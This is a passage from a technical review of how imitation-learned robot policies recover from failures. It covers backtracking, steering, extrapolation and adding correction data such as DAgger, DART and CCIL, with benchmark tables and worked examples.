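| SmolVLA | 61.00% | 68.40% | 7.40 | 19.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.72% | 96.32% | 1.60 | 30.3% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.32% | 92.40% | 7.08 | 48.2% |

SmolVLA's failures fell by 19.0%, from 975 to 790. $\pi_{0.5}$ had few failures to begin with, so its larger reduction of 30.3% was a drop from 132 to 92. The gain for $\pi_{0.5}$ is also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 3.14 points. Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of the five random seeds. On the other two, the gains were 7.2 points for SmolVLA, 0.7 for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 7.4 for $\pi_0$-FAST.

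Extra time doesn't explain the improvement, because all the runs, with and without Backtrack, had twice the usual step limit, and the steps spent going back counted towards it. Doubling the limit had already raised success without Backtrack by 2.3 to 3.7 points.

On three sets of shorter tasks, the effect ranged from a gain of 5.1 points to a loss of 0.4. One reason is that a retreat can spoil a run that would have succeeded. If $F$ is the share of runs that fail unaided, $S$ is the share that succeed, and Backtrack rescues a fraction $c$ of the failures but spoils a fraction $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

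$$cF-bS .$$

On one of these sets, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 99.2% of runs. Rescuing every failed run would add 0.8 percentage points, but causing 1 in 100 successful runs to fail would subtract about 1 point.

Unnecessary retreats are probably common. With $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO-Long, Backtrack intervened in 33.7% of runs, although the policy alone failed in only 14.7%. So more than half of the interventions were probably in runs that would have succeeded anyway. Most of those runs must still have succeeded, because the overall success rate rose. With $\pi_{0.5}$, however, lowering the threshold to 0.90 and allowing retreats of up to 150 steps made the success rate 1.9 points lower than the policy achieved alone.

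### When the arm goes back and the cup doesn't

Retracing a path can return an object as well as the arm if the gripper is holding the object. For example, if the robot is carrying the cup towards the wrong bin, it can reverse its motion to a point before the grasp. This takes the cup back to roughly where it stood and releases it there.

Retracing the arm's steps doesn't put back a cup that the robot has pushed or dropped. After a drop, the gripper returns to where it picked up the cup and opens, even though it is empty. The policy then has to find the cup in its new position, which may be as unfamiliar as the state the arm has just left. Retracing can make things worse if the cup has rolled into the arm's path.

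On MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, Landeg and Tambe compared Backtrack with an artificial version that put the arm back instantly. SmolVLA's success rate rose by 2.8 points when the arm had to travel back and by 5.7 points with the instant version. Each retreat used 100 of the 500 steps allowed, but the instant version was also more precise, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from lost time, inaccuracy, or disturbance of the scene. Backtrack has not been tested on a physical robot.

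*CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did use a physical arm. The system divides a task into subtasks such as grasping and placing. Near the end of each one, it uses a vision-language model to determine from camera images whether to continue or go back, and how far. If a cup has fallen, for example, the robot should return to the start of the grasping subtask. The arm reverses its recorded movements, the policy generates eight action sequences, and the robot carries out the one closest on average to the others. Without going back, the same trained policy succeeded in 89.3% of simulated runs on LIBERO. Success rose to 92.5% when it went back and chose a sequence at random, and to 95.3% with the full method.

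On the physical arm, the system completed 41 of 45 runs across three tasks, compared with 36 of 45 without correction. If correction made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 23% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The team then disrupted each run, for example by moving a plate just as the robot was about to release an apple onto it, and the robot still succeeded in about 80% of these runs. This shows that going back can help even when an object has moved, if the policy can handle the new position. The demonstrations had varied object positions by up to 30 cm in either direction, so many of the new positions may have been familiar.

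Policies struggle more when they have to put an object right before continuing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, collected 2,178 failures from large policies and sorted them into four levels, according to what the robot had to do next. Averaging the published results for six policies over four groups of tasks gives these recovery rates:

| What recovery requires | Average recovery rate |
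|---|---|
| Repeating the failed action | 33% |
| Adapting the action to a slightly changed object | 22% |
| Restoring an object that the task needs | 14% |
| Clearing up a change elsewhere that blocks the task | 3% |

The averages are rough because two different policies have identical published results at all four levels in one group of tasks, which may be a copying error. The rates aren't directly comparable with RoboRecover's, because Liu and colleagues kept the natural mix of failures instead of selecting for medium difficulty. Depending on the task group, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95% to 98% of ordinary LIBERO runs, but in only 16% to 33% of runs that started from a failure.

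Moving the arm back should help most with failures in the first row of the table, where the object is still in place. For the last two rows, the robot needs a new action, such as setting a bowl upright or moving something out of the way. Liu and colleagues also found that recovery became less frequent as policies carried out more actions, from 4 up to 32, before looking at the scene again. Long action chunks can limit compounding error, but they also delay a policy's response to an object that has just moved.

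A robot can also aim for a later stage of the task. *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that generates images of future states and chooses actions to reach them. After a failure, the method reuses one of the policy's earlier images as the goal, so the policy doesn't have to generate a new one from an unfamiliar scene. Average success on LIBERO tasks with injected failures rose from 56.3% to 74.0%. The experiment started each recovery at a time matched to the injected failure, but a robot in use would first have to detect the failure.

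## Where recovery fails when the demonstrations are incomplete

Demonstrations are nearly always incomplete. The gaps can make a recovery method intervene when nothing is wrong, or lead the robot to a state from which it can't finish the task.

### Good states that no demonstrator visited

A state may be rare or absent in the demonstrations because the demonstrators avoided it as bad, or because they never happened to reach it. Moving the cup next to the bin before the robot starts makes the task easier. But if no demonstration had a cup there, a method that returns objects to positions seen in the demonstrations would first push it back to the middle of the table.

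A partial remedy is to leave out of the state whatever the next action doesn't depend on. Doshi and colleagues measure each object's position $p$ relative to the gripper. In one version, they also treat every object further away than a distance $\lambda$ as if it were exactly that far away:

$$p \;\to\; \lambda\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}\quad\text{if } \lVert p\rVert\ge\lambda .$$

With $\lambda$ at 20 cm, cups at (30, 40) and (60, 80) are 50 cm and 100 cm away in the same direction, but the policy receives (12, 16) for both. A cup farther away than any in the demonstrations can therefore still produce a familiar input. If $\lambda$ is too small, the policy loses information it needs, such as the exact position of an obstacle the arm should already be avoiding. Coordinates centred on the gripper can also leave out the goal. If the cup has to go to an unmarked spot on the table, someone has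 to add that spot to the list of objects.

*Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes APPL, a system that divides demonstrations into skills such as opening a drawer. For each skill, a language model proposes several *structural priors*, which are assumptions about what the skill's actions depend on, and the system trains a separate diffusion policy for each prior. While the robot runs, a language-model agent reads descriptions of these policies and chooses which to use next.

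In one simulated task, the robot picks up a container of particles, pours them into a bowl and puts the container back. In the demonstrations, the container is always empty when the robot puts it back. When the goal was to put it back full, the agent detected that the policy for this last step did not depend on the particles, so it skipped the pouring, used that policy straight after the grasp and reached the goal. A familiarity score that included the particles would have flagged the full container as a problem.

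APPL solved 8 of 16 such tasks, in which skills came in a new order or started from a new situation. It solved 3 when the researchers hid the descriptions of the priors, the training data and the transitions between skills. Six tasks were solvable only with the descriptions and one only without them. Chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight. The approach also depends on the assumption being right. A full container is heavier than an empty one and can spill, so a policy that swings it quickly might fail.

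### Returning to the wrong stage

If a density combines all the steps of a task, moving toward higher density can take the robot to any of them. In an invented example, a gripper is at zero on a line, between two equally weighted clusters of data. One is centred 12 cm to the left, above the cup, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The other is centred 18 cm to the right, above the bin, with a standard deviation of 6 cm. The gripper should go left because the cup is still on the table.

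Up to a constant factor, the slope of the density at zero is

$$-\frac{12}{3^3}\,e^{-12^2/(2\cdot 3^2)}+\frac{18}{6^3}\,e^{-18^2/(2\cdot 6^2)}\approx -0.00015+0.00093 .$$

The pull to the right is about six times as strong as the pull to the left, so the gripper goes to the bin without the cup. The left cluster is nearer in centimetres, but it is four standard deviations away, while the right cluster is only three. If the gripper had started about 1.1 cm further left, it would have gone to the cup. The formula doesn't include task progress, such as whether the gripper is already holding the cup.

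The example may be fairly typical in that careful stages tend to leave narrow clusters and loose stages wide ones. People line up a grasp carefully, but they can carry a cup to a bin along many paths. Far from the demonstrations, the wide clusters dominate.

Gao and colleagues fit each keypoint's density to all time steps together, so their object-centred method has the same weakness. Reichlin and colleagues use whether the gripper is open or closed as a sign of the stage, but a gripper that has closed on nothing indicates the wrong stage. Dividing the demonstrations into stages, as Lin and colleagues did, helps only if the robot can tell which stage it is in.

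Elapsed time is a poor guide to how far a robot has progressed through a task. In the real-robot tests of *Bilinear Flow Policy*, one comparison method matched each moment of a run with the corresponding moment of a demonstration. Once the robot fell behind, the method could not match it to an earlier moment, and the robot often froze. When it had to put a mug on a plate, it tended to freeze during the grasp.

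### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

After a robot drops a cup, everything in the scene can still be in a familiar place. In a second invented example, the demonstrations contain only two states, "arm over bin, cup held" and "arm over table, cup on table", equally often. The robot then drops the cup on the table on its way to the bin. One model estimates separate probabilities for the arm's state and the cup's state and multiplies them, while a joint model counts how often each combination of the two occurs.

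| State | Separate model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Arm over bin, cup held | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Arm over table, cup on table | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Arm over bin, cup on table | 0.25 | 0 |
| Arm over table, cup held | 0.25 | 0 |

In the separate model, the arm is over the bin half the time and the cup is on the table half the time, so the state after the drop has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each demonstrated state has the same probability, so no threshold can separate the state after the drop from the demonstrated ones. The joint model assigns the state after the drop a probability of zero.

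The joint model also gives zero to the last state in the table, in which the robot has just picked up the cup and nothing is wrong. Real demonstrations would include that moment, but they can't include every harmless combination. If the cup and the bin can each be in 20 places, there are 400 layouts, and 120 demonstrations show at most 120 of them. A joint model therefore detects the dropped cup but also raises more false alarms.

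Gao and colleagues reason that returning the environment's state to the training distribution also returns the camera images to it. This is true when the whole state returns, including how its parts are combined. But their method restores only the object's pose, because they consider restoring everything at once too hard. After the drop in the example, the cup is already in a familiar place, so the base policy would take over with the arm in the wrong place.

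New combinations of familiar features sometimes cause failures. Jiang, Hu and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, each with two layout features that varied, such as the positions of a nut and its peg. In the demonstrations, both features were at the low end of their range or both were at the high end. The tests also included crossed layouts, with one feature low and the other high. After 20 demonstrations per task, an ordinary diffusion policy succeeded in every test with familiar layouts and, going by the published averages, in about 68% of tests with crossed layouts. An alarm for every crossed layout would have interrupted about two successful runs for each failure it caught.

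Their language model could sometimes design a policy that avoided the problem. In the nut task's demonstrations, the positions of the nut and peg always changed together, so a policy could use one as a clue to the other. A redesigned policy gave little weight to the peg until the robot had lifted the nut. With five demonstrations, success in unfamiliar layouts rose from 41% to 94%, although the new design changed several other things too. The language model had also been given its earlier designs' results on a separate set of unfamiliar layouts, information that the demonstrations didn't contain.

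### When the robot can't get back

Some changes, such as a broken cup, are permanent, while others are reversible but only with actions the robot hasn't learned. Jiang, Hu and colleagues found several of the second kind when they examined APPL's failures on five longer simulated tasks. A scripted planner had supplied twelve successful demonstrations per task, none of which included a failure or recovery.

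In one task, the robot had to take a red block out of a drawer and put a blue one in. Sometimes a grasp pushed the drawer shut. The robot had policies for opening the drawer, but they were trained to start from other arm positions, and none worked from the arm's new position. In other runs, the robot missed a grasp or dropped a peg or a container of particles, and it had no skill for going back to a lost object.

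Performing skills in a new order could have the same effect, even without an accident. The robot was supposed to open a box, take out a peg and insert it in a hole. It failed when the box was already open and the arm was in its home position, because in the demonstrations the arm always reached for the peg just after opening the lid. It also failed when the peg started on the table beside the closed box. Both starts left the robot less to do than the demonstrated one.

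The paper doesn't give the number of failures from each cause, but most of the tests were possible. When the objects were in slightly unfamiliar positions, less than 3 cm from their usual ones, the scripted planner, which could read the simulator's exact state, completed 37 of 40 runs. APPL completed 20, and a single diffusion policy for the whole task completed 4. The team chose these distances after seeing results on larger ones, so the success rates would probably be lower for bigger displacements.

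A robot can at least check for a route before setting off. The taxi planner of Ponnambalam and colleagues does this and asks a person for help if it finds none. The check is only as reliable as the planner's model, and someone has to be available to help. Adding skills for reopening the drawer or picking up a lost peg would let the robot recover in more cases, but somebody has to foresee those cases.

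### Pauses and mistakes in the demonstrations

Incomplete demonstrations can also contain too many samples of some states. Slow stretches raise the density of the data around the states they cover, and a pause raises it most because it adds many copies of one state. In the main task of Reichlin and colleagues, a demonstration took an average of 46 steps. At ten steps a second, a five-second pause would add 50 steps at one point, more than the average demonstration contains. If ten of their 120 demonstrations had included such a pause in the same place, about 8% of the data would have come from there.

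Pauses in the demonstrations create a peak in the density of the training data. A recovery method that follows the slope of the density moves the gripper to this peak and leaves it there, because the slope at the top is zero. The base policy may not move the gripper away, since it learned from the same pauses. Recovery could therefore worsen the hovering that Zeng and colleagues observed in cloned policies, though nobody seems to have tested this.

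Spacing the recorded states evenly by distance instead of time would flatten these peaks, but it would also remove useful pauses, such as when the arm holds still while the gripper closes.

Mistakes in demonstrations are hard to filter out. A demonstrator might close the gripper beside the cup, notice, open it and try again. The empty, closed gripper is now part of the training data, so a familiarity score is less likely to flag the same mistake when the robot makes it. Deleting that part of the recording would fix the score but also remove an example of how to retry. Mao and colleagues' method handles this better because it gives more weight to states that led to good results, but it requires recorded rewards.

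### When the scene changes during the task

If someone moves the cup during a run, a recovery policy that follows a density based on the first image, like that of Reichlin and colleagues, still leads the gripper to the cup's old position. The base policy uses the current image and may head for the new one. As the gripper gets further from the old route, the density falls and the recovery policy gets more weight. The gripper could stop partway, where the two policies' commands cancel out.

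The latest image can't simply replace the first one, because it shows the gripper. A robot could move its arm out of view and take a new first image, or a program could remove the arm from the latest image. Both options require the robot to notice that something has moved.

Gao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating the object's pose as the robot runs, but their density for that object still comes from the old scenes. If someone moves the bin, the familiar path for the cup leads to where the bin used to be.

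### What the demonstrations can't settle

These failures all happen because demonstrations show what an expert's actions did in certain states, but don't determine what any action would do elsewhere. For example, two tables might be identical wherever the demonstrators worked, but have different far corners, one flat and one sloping towards the edge. Both tables produce the same demonstrations, so a method that uses nothing else has to choose the same push for a cup in that corner. The push brings the cup back on the flat table, but may send it onto the floor on the other.

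When a robot arm is somewhere the demonstrations don't cover, even the claim that a command to move left will move it left is an assumption. This assumption is usually safe, so it is easy to overlook. Doshi and colleagues likewise argue that behaviour cloning needs further assumptions to work outside its data. Recovery methods differ mainly in which assumptions or extra data they use.

| What the method adds | Example | What this provides outside the demonstrations | When it fails |
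|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of arm movements, learned from separate recordings | Reichlin and colleagues | A command moves the gripper by the same amount everywhere | The arm touches something, has to rotate, or works in a rearranged scene |
| Object frames, with a shape model and pose estimates | Gao and colleagues | Pushing and grasping work the same way all over the table | The object is soft, tipped over or beside a wall, or its estimated pose is wrong |
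| Rollouts of the robot's own policies | Sun and Song | Recorded results of actions that an expert would avoid | The robot deviates in a way that the rollouts don't cover |
| Online interaction, in which the robot practises and learns repeatedly | Cideron and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues | Results of actions in the states that the improving robot reaches | Practice is too costly or dangerous, or the simulator is wrong |

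Symmetry and object frames need little data and can apply far from the demonstrations, but they fail abruptly where their assumptions are false. Rollouts and practice can reveal a sloping corner if the robot goes there. When done in simulation, they also depend on the simulator's assumptions. In GUARD's palm-up task, for example, the real screwdriver turned in a way that the simulated one rarely did.

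More testing on demonstrated states doesn't make up for incomplete demonstrations. Jiang, Hu and colleagues tested each of APPL's policies from the twelve starting points demonstrated for its skill and gave the scores to the agent that chooses between policies. This helped on four of the five longer tasks, but on the peg task, success with displaced objects fell from 8 of 8 runs to 1 of 8.

The cause was a policy for turning the peg, which scored 0 out of 12. In all twelve tests, it turned the peg correctly after about 350 to 380 steps but spoiled the result by the time the test ended at step 570. In actual use, the agent could have stopped the policy in time, but it chose a worse one because of the score.

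### When the goal itself is outside the data

Returning to familiar states is the wrong aim if the task has to end somewhere new. If every demonstration had the bin on the right of the table and it is now on the left, each step that carries the cup towards the bin may take the robot further from its data. A recovery method would keep pulling the robot back towards the states it was trained on. The robot could try to move the bin back, but the owner may have had a reason for moving it. Otherwise, the policy has to *extrapolate*, or work out suitable actions beyond the range of its data.

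A simple rule sometimes extrapolates well. In one of APPL's drawer-opening tests, the demonstrated sideways and forward commands were roughly proportional to the gap between the robot's hand and the handle. The language model built that rule into the policy, so the network only had to learn what the rule didn't capture. With two demonstrations, the success rate rose from 75% to 100% when the cabinet was in unfamiliar positions and at unfamiliar angles.

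*Bilinear Flow Policy* learns a rule of this kind when nobody can write it down. The policy receives the goal as an explicit input, such as the plate's position. It finds a similar moment in a demonstration, called the *anchor*, and computes the difference between that moment and the current situation. If the demonstrations had plates at 10, 20 and 30 cm, a plate at 40 cm is new only as a combination of a familiar anchor (30 cm) and a difference (10 cm) that is familiar from comparing the demonstrations with one another.

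To make use of this, the policy restricts how the anchor and the difference can combine. At each step of generating an action, the flow policy's push on the action's $k$-th number is

$$v_k=\langle f_k(\delta),\,g_k(z)\rangle ,$$

where $z$ is the encoded anchor and $\delta$ is the encoded difference. The networks $f_k$ and $g_k$ each output a short list of numbers, and the formula multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Both networks also receive the unfinished action. If $f$ outputs $(1,\delta)$ and $g$ outputs $(z,1)$, the result is $z+\delta$. For the new plate this is 30 + 10 = 40, the right place to go, although no demonstration went there.

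The paper proves that a small training error then limits the error at new goals, provided that the true relationship has this simple form and the differences are familiar. A plate at 60 cm fails the second condition in the example, because it is 30 cm from the nearest anchor and no two demonstrations are that far apart. In the paper's tests, errors were larger where the differences were less familiar. A robot could therefore treat an unfamiliar difference as a warning, whereas a density over plate positions would flag every new position alike.

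Across seven simulated settings with camera images, the success rate at new goals averaged 79% and ranged from 48% for stacking a cube to 100% for pushing one. An ordinary flow policy with the same inputs averaged 30%, and an earlier bilinear method averaged 58%. With exact positions from the simulator in place of images, the 79% average rose to 96%, so extracting useful differences from images seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

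The real-robot tests involved putting a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube:

| Method | Mug, new goals | Pipette, new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow policy | 18% | 18% |
| Earlier bilinear method | 45% | 34% |
| *Bilinear Flow Policy* | 51% | 50% |

Each figure comes from at least 100 runs, enough to show a clear advantage over the ordinary policy. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 6 points between the two bilinear methods on the mug task about half the time. Half the runs still failed, and all the methods did far better at familiar goals. The policy also needs a goal that can be expressed in a few numbers, so it can't yet take a written instruction or a picture of the desired result.

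Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026), in *VG-Steer*, steer an existing policy instead of training a new one. Their method finds a successful earlier run that resembles the current task. A vision-language model picks out the relationships that mattered at each stage of that run, such as the distance from the gripper to a cable, the angle of the gripper and how far it was open. While the policy generates its next actions $A$, the method adjusts them to reduce

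$$\frac12\sum_{n}\sum_{t} w_n\big(d^{\,n}_t(A)-d^{*n}_t\big)^2 ,$$

where $d^{\,n}_t(A)$ is the predicted value of relationship $n$ after $t$ steps, $d^{*n}_t$ is its value in the earlier run, and $w_n$ is its importance. If the gripper closed from 20 cm to 10 cm from the cable in the earlier run, the robot should do the same wherever the cable is now.

The method also partly addresses returning to the wrong stage. It estimates how far the task has progressed by comparing the current relationships with those in the earlier run, and this estimate can go backwards. If the cable slips out of the gripper, the targets should go back to those for approaching the cable. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may still follow the targets for the wrong stage.

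On simulated tasks with changed positions or goals, steering raised the average success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 26.3% to 37.5%. VLS, a competing steering method, reached 29.8%. Both methods received the position of every object from the simulator. Results were substantially worse with ordinary camera-based recognition, and the team considers perception the largest source of error. Steering raised the success rate of GR00T N1.7, another large policy, only from 9.9% to 11.8%.

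The team then used a real arm controlled by a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ fine-tuned on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag. They tested the cable in 16 places, three times each, and measured each place's distance from the training positions in standard deviations of about 6 cm.

| Distance from training positions | Policy alone | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 standard deviations | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
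| 2 to 4.5 | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Over 4.5 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Chance alone would produce the improvement in the middle band about 3% of the time, and the improvement over all 48 runs about 10% of the time. With steering, the distance at which half the runs succeed increased by 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 3.5 cm. In this test the cable was in a new place but the bag was not, so moving the cable back to a familiar position might also have worked. Neither this paper nor *Bilinear Flow Policy* compares extrapolation with a method that first returns objects to familiar positions.

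In a test with new objects, the robot couldn't reach its goal by returning to states in its training data. Bucker and colleagues put a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table and named one as the target, although the policy had learned only to bag cables. The policy went for the named object in 13 of 24 runs without steering and in 23 of 24 with it. It bagged that object in 8 runs without steering and 15 with it. If steering had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

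The difference between reaching 23 objects and bagging 15 reflects the main limit of steering. Steering can change where the arm goes, but the grasp still comes from the original policy, and stronger guidance during contact can disrupt it. The same was true of the cables, where the gripper usually arrived above the cable even in the steered runs that failed.

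## Adding recovery examples to the training data

The main alternative to steering a robot back to familiar states is to fill gaps in the demonstrations with examples of what to do after something has gone wrong. If the training data include a gripper with one finger on the cup's rim, along with the command that lifts it off, the policy can correct this mistake itself. The robot then needs no detector or recovery policy for that case, but someone has to collect or generate the example.

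### Three ways to get corrections

Ordinary demonstrations contain few corrections because skilled people make few mistakes. In *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced, the robot makes the mistakes and the expert labels them:

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrations $D$.
2. In round $i$, run the robot. At each step, carry out the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the current policy's action otherwise.
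3. For every state $s$ the robot visits, record the expert's action $\pi^*(s)$, even if the robot did something else.
4. Add these pairs to $D$.
5. Train a new policy on all of $D$ and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The probability $\beta_i$ falls towards zero, so the later rounds cover the states that the robot reaches by itself. If the policy puts a finger on the rim, the expert's label might be "up 2 cm". The next policy learns from this label, but the current run doesn't benefit because the robot has already carried out its own command. Keeping the old pairs in $D$ makes the new policy less likely to forget the examples from earlier rounds.

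DAgger needs an expert label for every step, so a run of 100 steps needs 100 labels. This is easy for a computer program but hard for a person, who has to choose commands for an arm that doesn't respond to them. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person takes over when the robot gets into trouble, corrects it and hands back control. Both methods require letting an imperfect policy make mistakes on the robot.

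*DART*, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the expert in control and adds noise to the expert's commands. Suppose the expert commands 1 cm to the left and the robot moves 1.3 cm. The intended 1 cm is recorded. The gripper is now 0.3 cm too far left, so the expert might command only 0.7 cm next, which adds a small correction to the data. DART shapes the noise to resemble the learned policy's errors. If those errors are larger sideways than vertically, DART adds more sideways noise. Measuring the errors requires training a policy between rounds of demonstrations.

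*CCIL* (2023) generates corrections from the existing demonstrations, without further help from the expert. It first trains a dynamics model $\hat f(s,a)$ that predicts how the state will change after an action. The training encourages local continuity, meaning that a small change in the state should cause only a small change in the prediction. For each demonstrated state $s^*$ and action $a^*$, the method then searches for a state from which the same action would lead to $s^*$:

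$$s^G=\arg\min_s\lVert s+\hat f(s,a^*)-s^*\rVert .$$

The pair $(s^G,a^*)$ is a candidate training example. Suppose a demonstrator moves the gripper sideways to a point 10 cm above the table and then lowers it by 1 cm, so $a^*$ at that point is "down 1 cm". The search finds $s^G$, the position 11 cm above the table, because moving down 1 cm from there leads to the demonstrated point. The new example teaches the policy to lower the gripper when it is too high, although no demonstrator moved it to that position.

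The last step rejects candidates whose estimated error is too large. Continuity makes this estimate possible. For example, if the true and predicted changes in state each vary by at most 0.2 cm per centimetre between states, and the model is exact at the demonstrated state, its error 1 cm away is at most 0.4 cm. Ordinary behaviour cloning then trains a policy on the accepted candidates and the original demonstrations.

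The continuity assumption is reasonable in free space but weak at the edge of the cup, where moving the gripper 1 mm can determine whether it closes around the rim or knocks the cup over. Corrections are particularly valuable near the edge, but a smooth model is least reliable there.

### How much coverage is enough

Demonstrations can't cover every possible deviation, so it matters which ones they need to cover. The theory depends on a strong form of stability. Compare two runs of the same system that start in states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and receive commands $u_k$ and $u'_k$. The system is *exponentially incrementally stable* if, for some $C\ge1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

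$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^t\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert .$$

With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, two runs that start 1 cm apart and receive identical commands are at most 0.35 cm apart after ten steps.

The exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for smooth policies with at most a fixed amount of noise can occur even when a smooth, deterministic system has this property both by itself and under the expert's control. Their result also assumes that the learner has only noise-free demonstrations, doesn't know the dynamics and produces a policy that uses only the current state. Under these assumptions, there are problems where a learner can reduce its error on the expert's data to about $\epsilon$, but its error over $H$ steps of execution is at least proportional to

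$$\min\{1.05^H\epsilon,\;1/(ML^2)\}.$$

$L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the learned policy can be. The second term caps the growth.

A small example from their proof shows that demonstrations can fail to show how to correct an error. Let $x$ be an error in a direction that the demonstrations never vary, and let $a$ be how strongly the policy responds to it. For one choice of numbers, a policy that matches the expert on the demonstrations turns $x$ into $(1.5+a)x$ on one system and $(-0.875+a)x$ on another. The expert removes the error in one step by using $a=-1.5$ on the first system and $a=0.875$ on the second.

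The demonstrations look the same on both systems because $x$ is always zero, so the learner can't tell which value of $a$ to use. With the best compromise, $a=-0.3125$, the error grows by about 19% per step on either system and reaches 31 times its original size after 20 steps. One recording of the expert correcting a small $x$ would reveal the right value.

Simchowitz and colleagues also define how widely demonstrations must be spread for plain behaviour cloning to avoid exponential error growth. At every step after the first, the expert's states must have a smooth density over the whole state space, with little probability near the edge of the covered region. The expert must stabilise the system, the expert and learned policies must be smooth, deterministic and bounded, and the training error must already be small. The execution error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the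 task, apart from a term for the states near the edge. The density condition is hard for robot data to meet. For example, a cup that always stands on the table violates it because the cup's height never varies.

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on action chunking and data collection, need much less variation. They add noise of size $\sigma$ to the expert's actions in half of the demonstrations, record the intended actions as labels, and leave the other half undisturbed. Like DART, this teaches corrections around the expert's path, but it takes one round of collection and doesn't require a trained policy first. They prove that

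$$J_{\text{run}}\le K\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,J_{\text{train}} ,$$

where $J_{\text{train}}$ is the squared error in action on the mixed data, and $J_{\text{run}}$ is the squared gap between the policy's run and the expert's over $T$ steps. The constant $K$ depends on the system but not on $T$. The result assumes that the expert keeps the system stable, that the dynamics and both policies are smooth, and that the noise is below a limit set by that smoothness. Below the limit, more noise is better: for the same training error, doubling $\sigma$ cuts the bound to a quarter.

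Adding noise to the actions is enough because a policy's errors also enter through its actions, so both push the system in the same directions. The directions in which errors grow fastest get the most exploration. Noise in the arm's commands doesn't lift an untouched cup off the table, but the training data doesn't need that state because the policy's errors don't cause it either.

The undisturbed half of the demonstrations also matters, because random disturbances don't average out in a nonlinear system, and the noisy runs can drift away from the expert's usual path. A policy trained only on noisy runs can still have some error on the usual path, no matter how well it fits its training data.

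In simulation, this simple noise helped a two-legged runner about as much as DAgger and DART did. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse, partly because the learned policy's own runs were poor. Recording the noisy actions, instead of the intended ones, as labels ruined the runner's performance. The experts in these tests were trained networks, which can give a precise command in any state. A person may be less consistent when the robot keeps altering their commands. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that uniform noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous work.

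Action chunking needs no extra data, but its guarantee assumes that the system is stable and that the policy's planned actions would also be stable under the dynamics the policy implicitly expects. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action doesn't help. Chunking performed very badly on the simulated runner, which is unstable without feedback.

All of these guarantees concern small deviations in smooth systems. They don't cover larger ones, such as a cup falling over, where the policy needs examples of a different movement.

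### Choosing which failures to record

Recording recoveries from larger failures on a robot is slow because someone has to set up each failure, correct it by remote control and reset the scene. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used a first-person camera to record people making the corrections with their own hands. An operator produced about 517 usable recoveries an hour this way, compared with 49 on the robot, counting time spent on setup and discarded attempts.

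A hand doesn't move like a gripper, so the method transfers only a rough description of each correction. For a short window of future movement, it computes four numbers that summarise how far the hand or gripper still has to move and how that movement is spread over time. The numbers leave out direction, which the robot learns, along with contact, from its own recordings. A second output, the *recovery gate*, estimates whether the robot needs to recover, and the four numbers influence the robot's actions only to the extent that the gate is open.

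The team tested the method on four real tasks, including putting a brush in a cup and stacking cubes, with 20 runs per task from normal starts and 20 from failures. Every policy learned from 50 successful robot demonstrations per task, plus the data listed here:

| Added data | Success from normal starts | Success from failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
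| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Same data, with the gate and correction summary | 80.0% | 85.0% |

More successful demonstrations didn't teach recovery by themselves, and human recoveries helped little until the training data also included the robot's own recoveries. The last two rows differ by 11 of 80 runs, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

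Including human recordings improved recovery more than spending the same operator time on robot recoveries alone. Training on 80 robot recoveries and no human ones, which takes about the same operator time as 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, gave a 60% success rate when starting from failures. Replacing more of the robot data was less effective than the 50/300 mix, with 20 robot recoveries and 600 human ones giving 75%. The test failures came from the same range as the robot's recovery data, though not from the same starting positions, so the results don't show that the robot could handle a kind of failure that nobody had recorded.

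Concentrating on the failures a policy actually has also saves labour. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran each policy 100 times and measured its errors at critical moments, such as the gap between gripper and object when the gripper closed. For each stage of the task, they fitted separate distributions to the position error along each of three axes and the rotation error about the vertical axis. They then drew new errors from these distributions, let each error take its physical effect, and collected a short correction from the resulting state. A motion planner supplied the corrections in simulation, and a person supplied them on the real robot. Each correction ended as soon as the robot had recovered, for example by regaining its grasp.

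Drawing errors from these distributions worked better than spreading the same number of examples evenly over the same range. Average success on five simulated tasks was 56.6% instead of 44.4% with $\pi_0$, and 24.6% instead of 15.8% with $\pi_0$-FAST. If a gripper usually closes too early and seldom too far to the side, sampling evenly uses many examples on rare mistakes. But fitting the four errors separately ignores any correlation between them. If the gripper tends to twist only when it also closes early, some generated failures will be combinations that the policy never produces.

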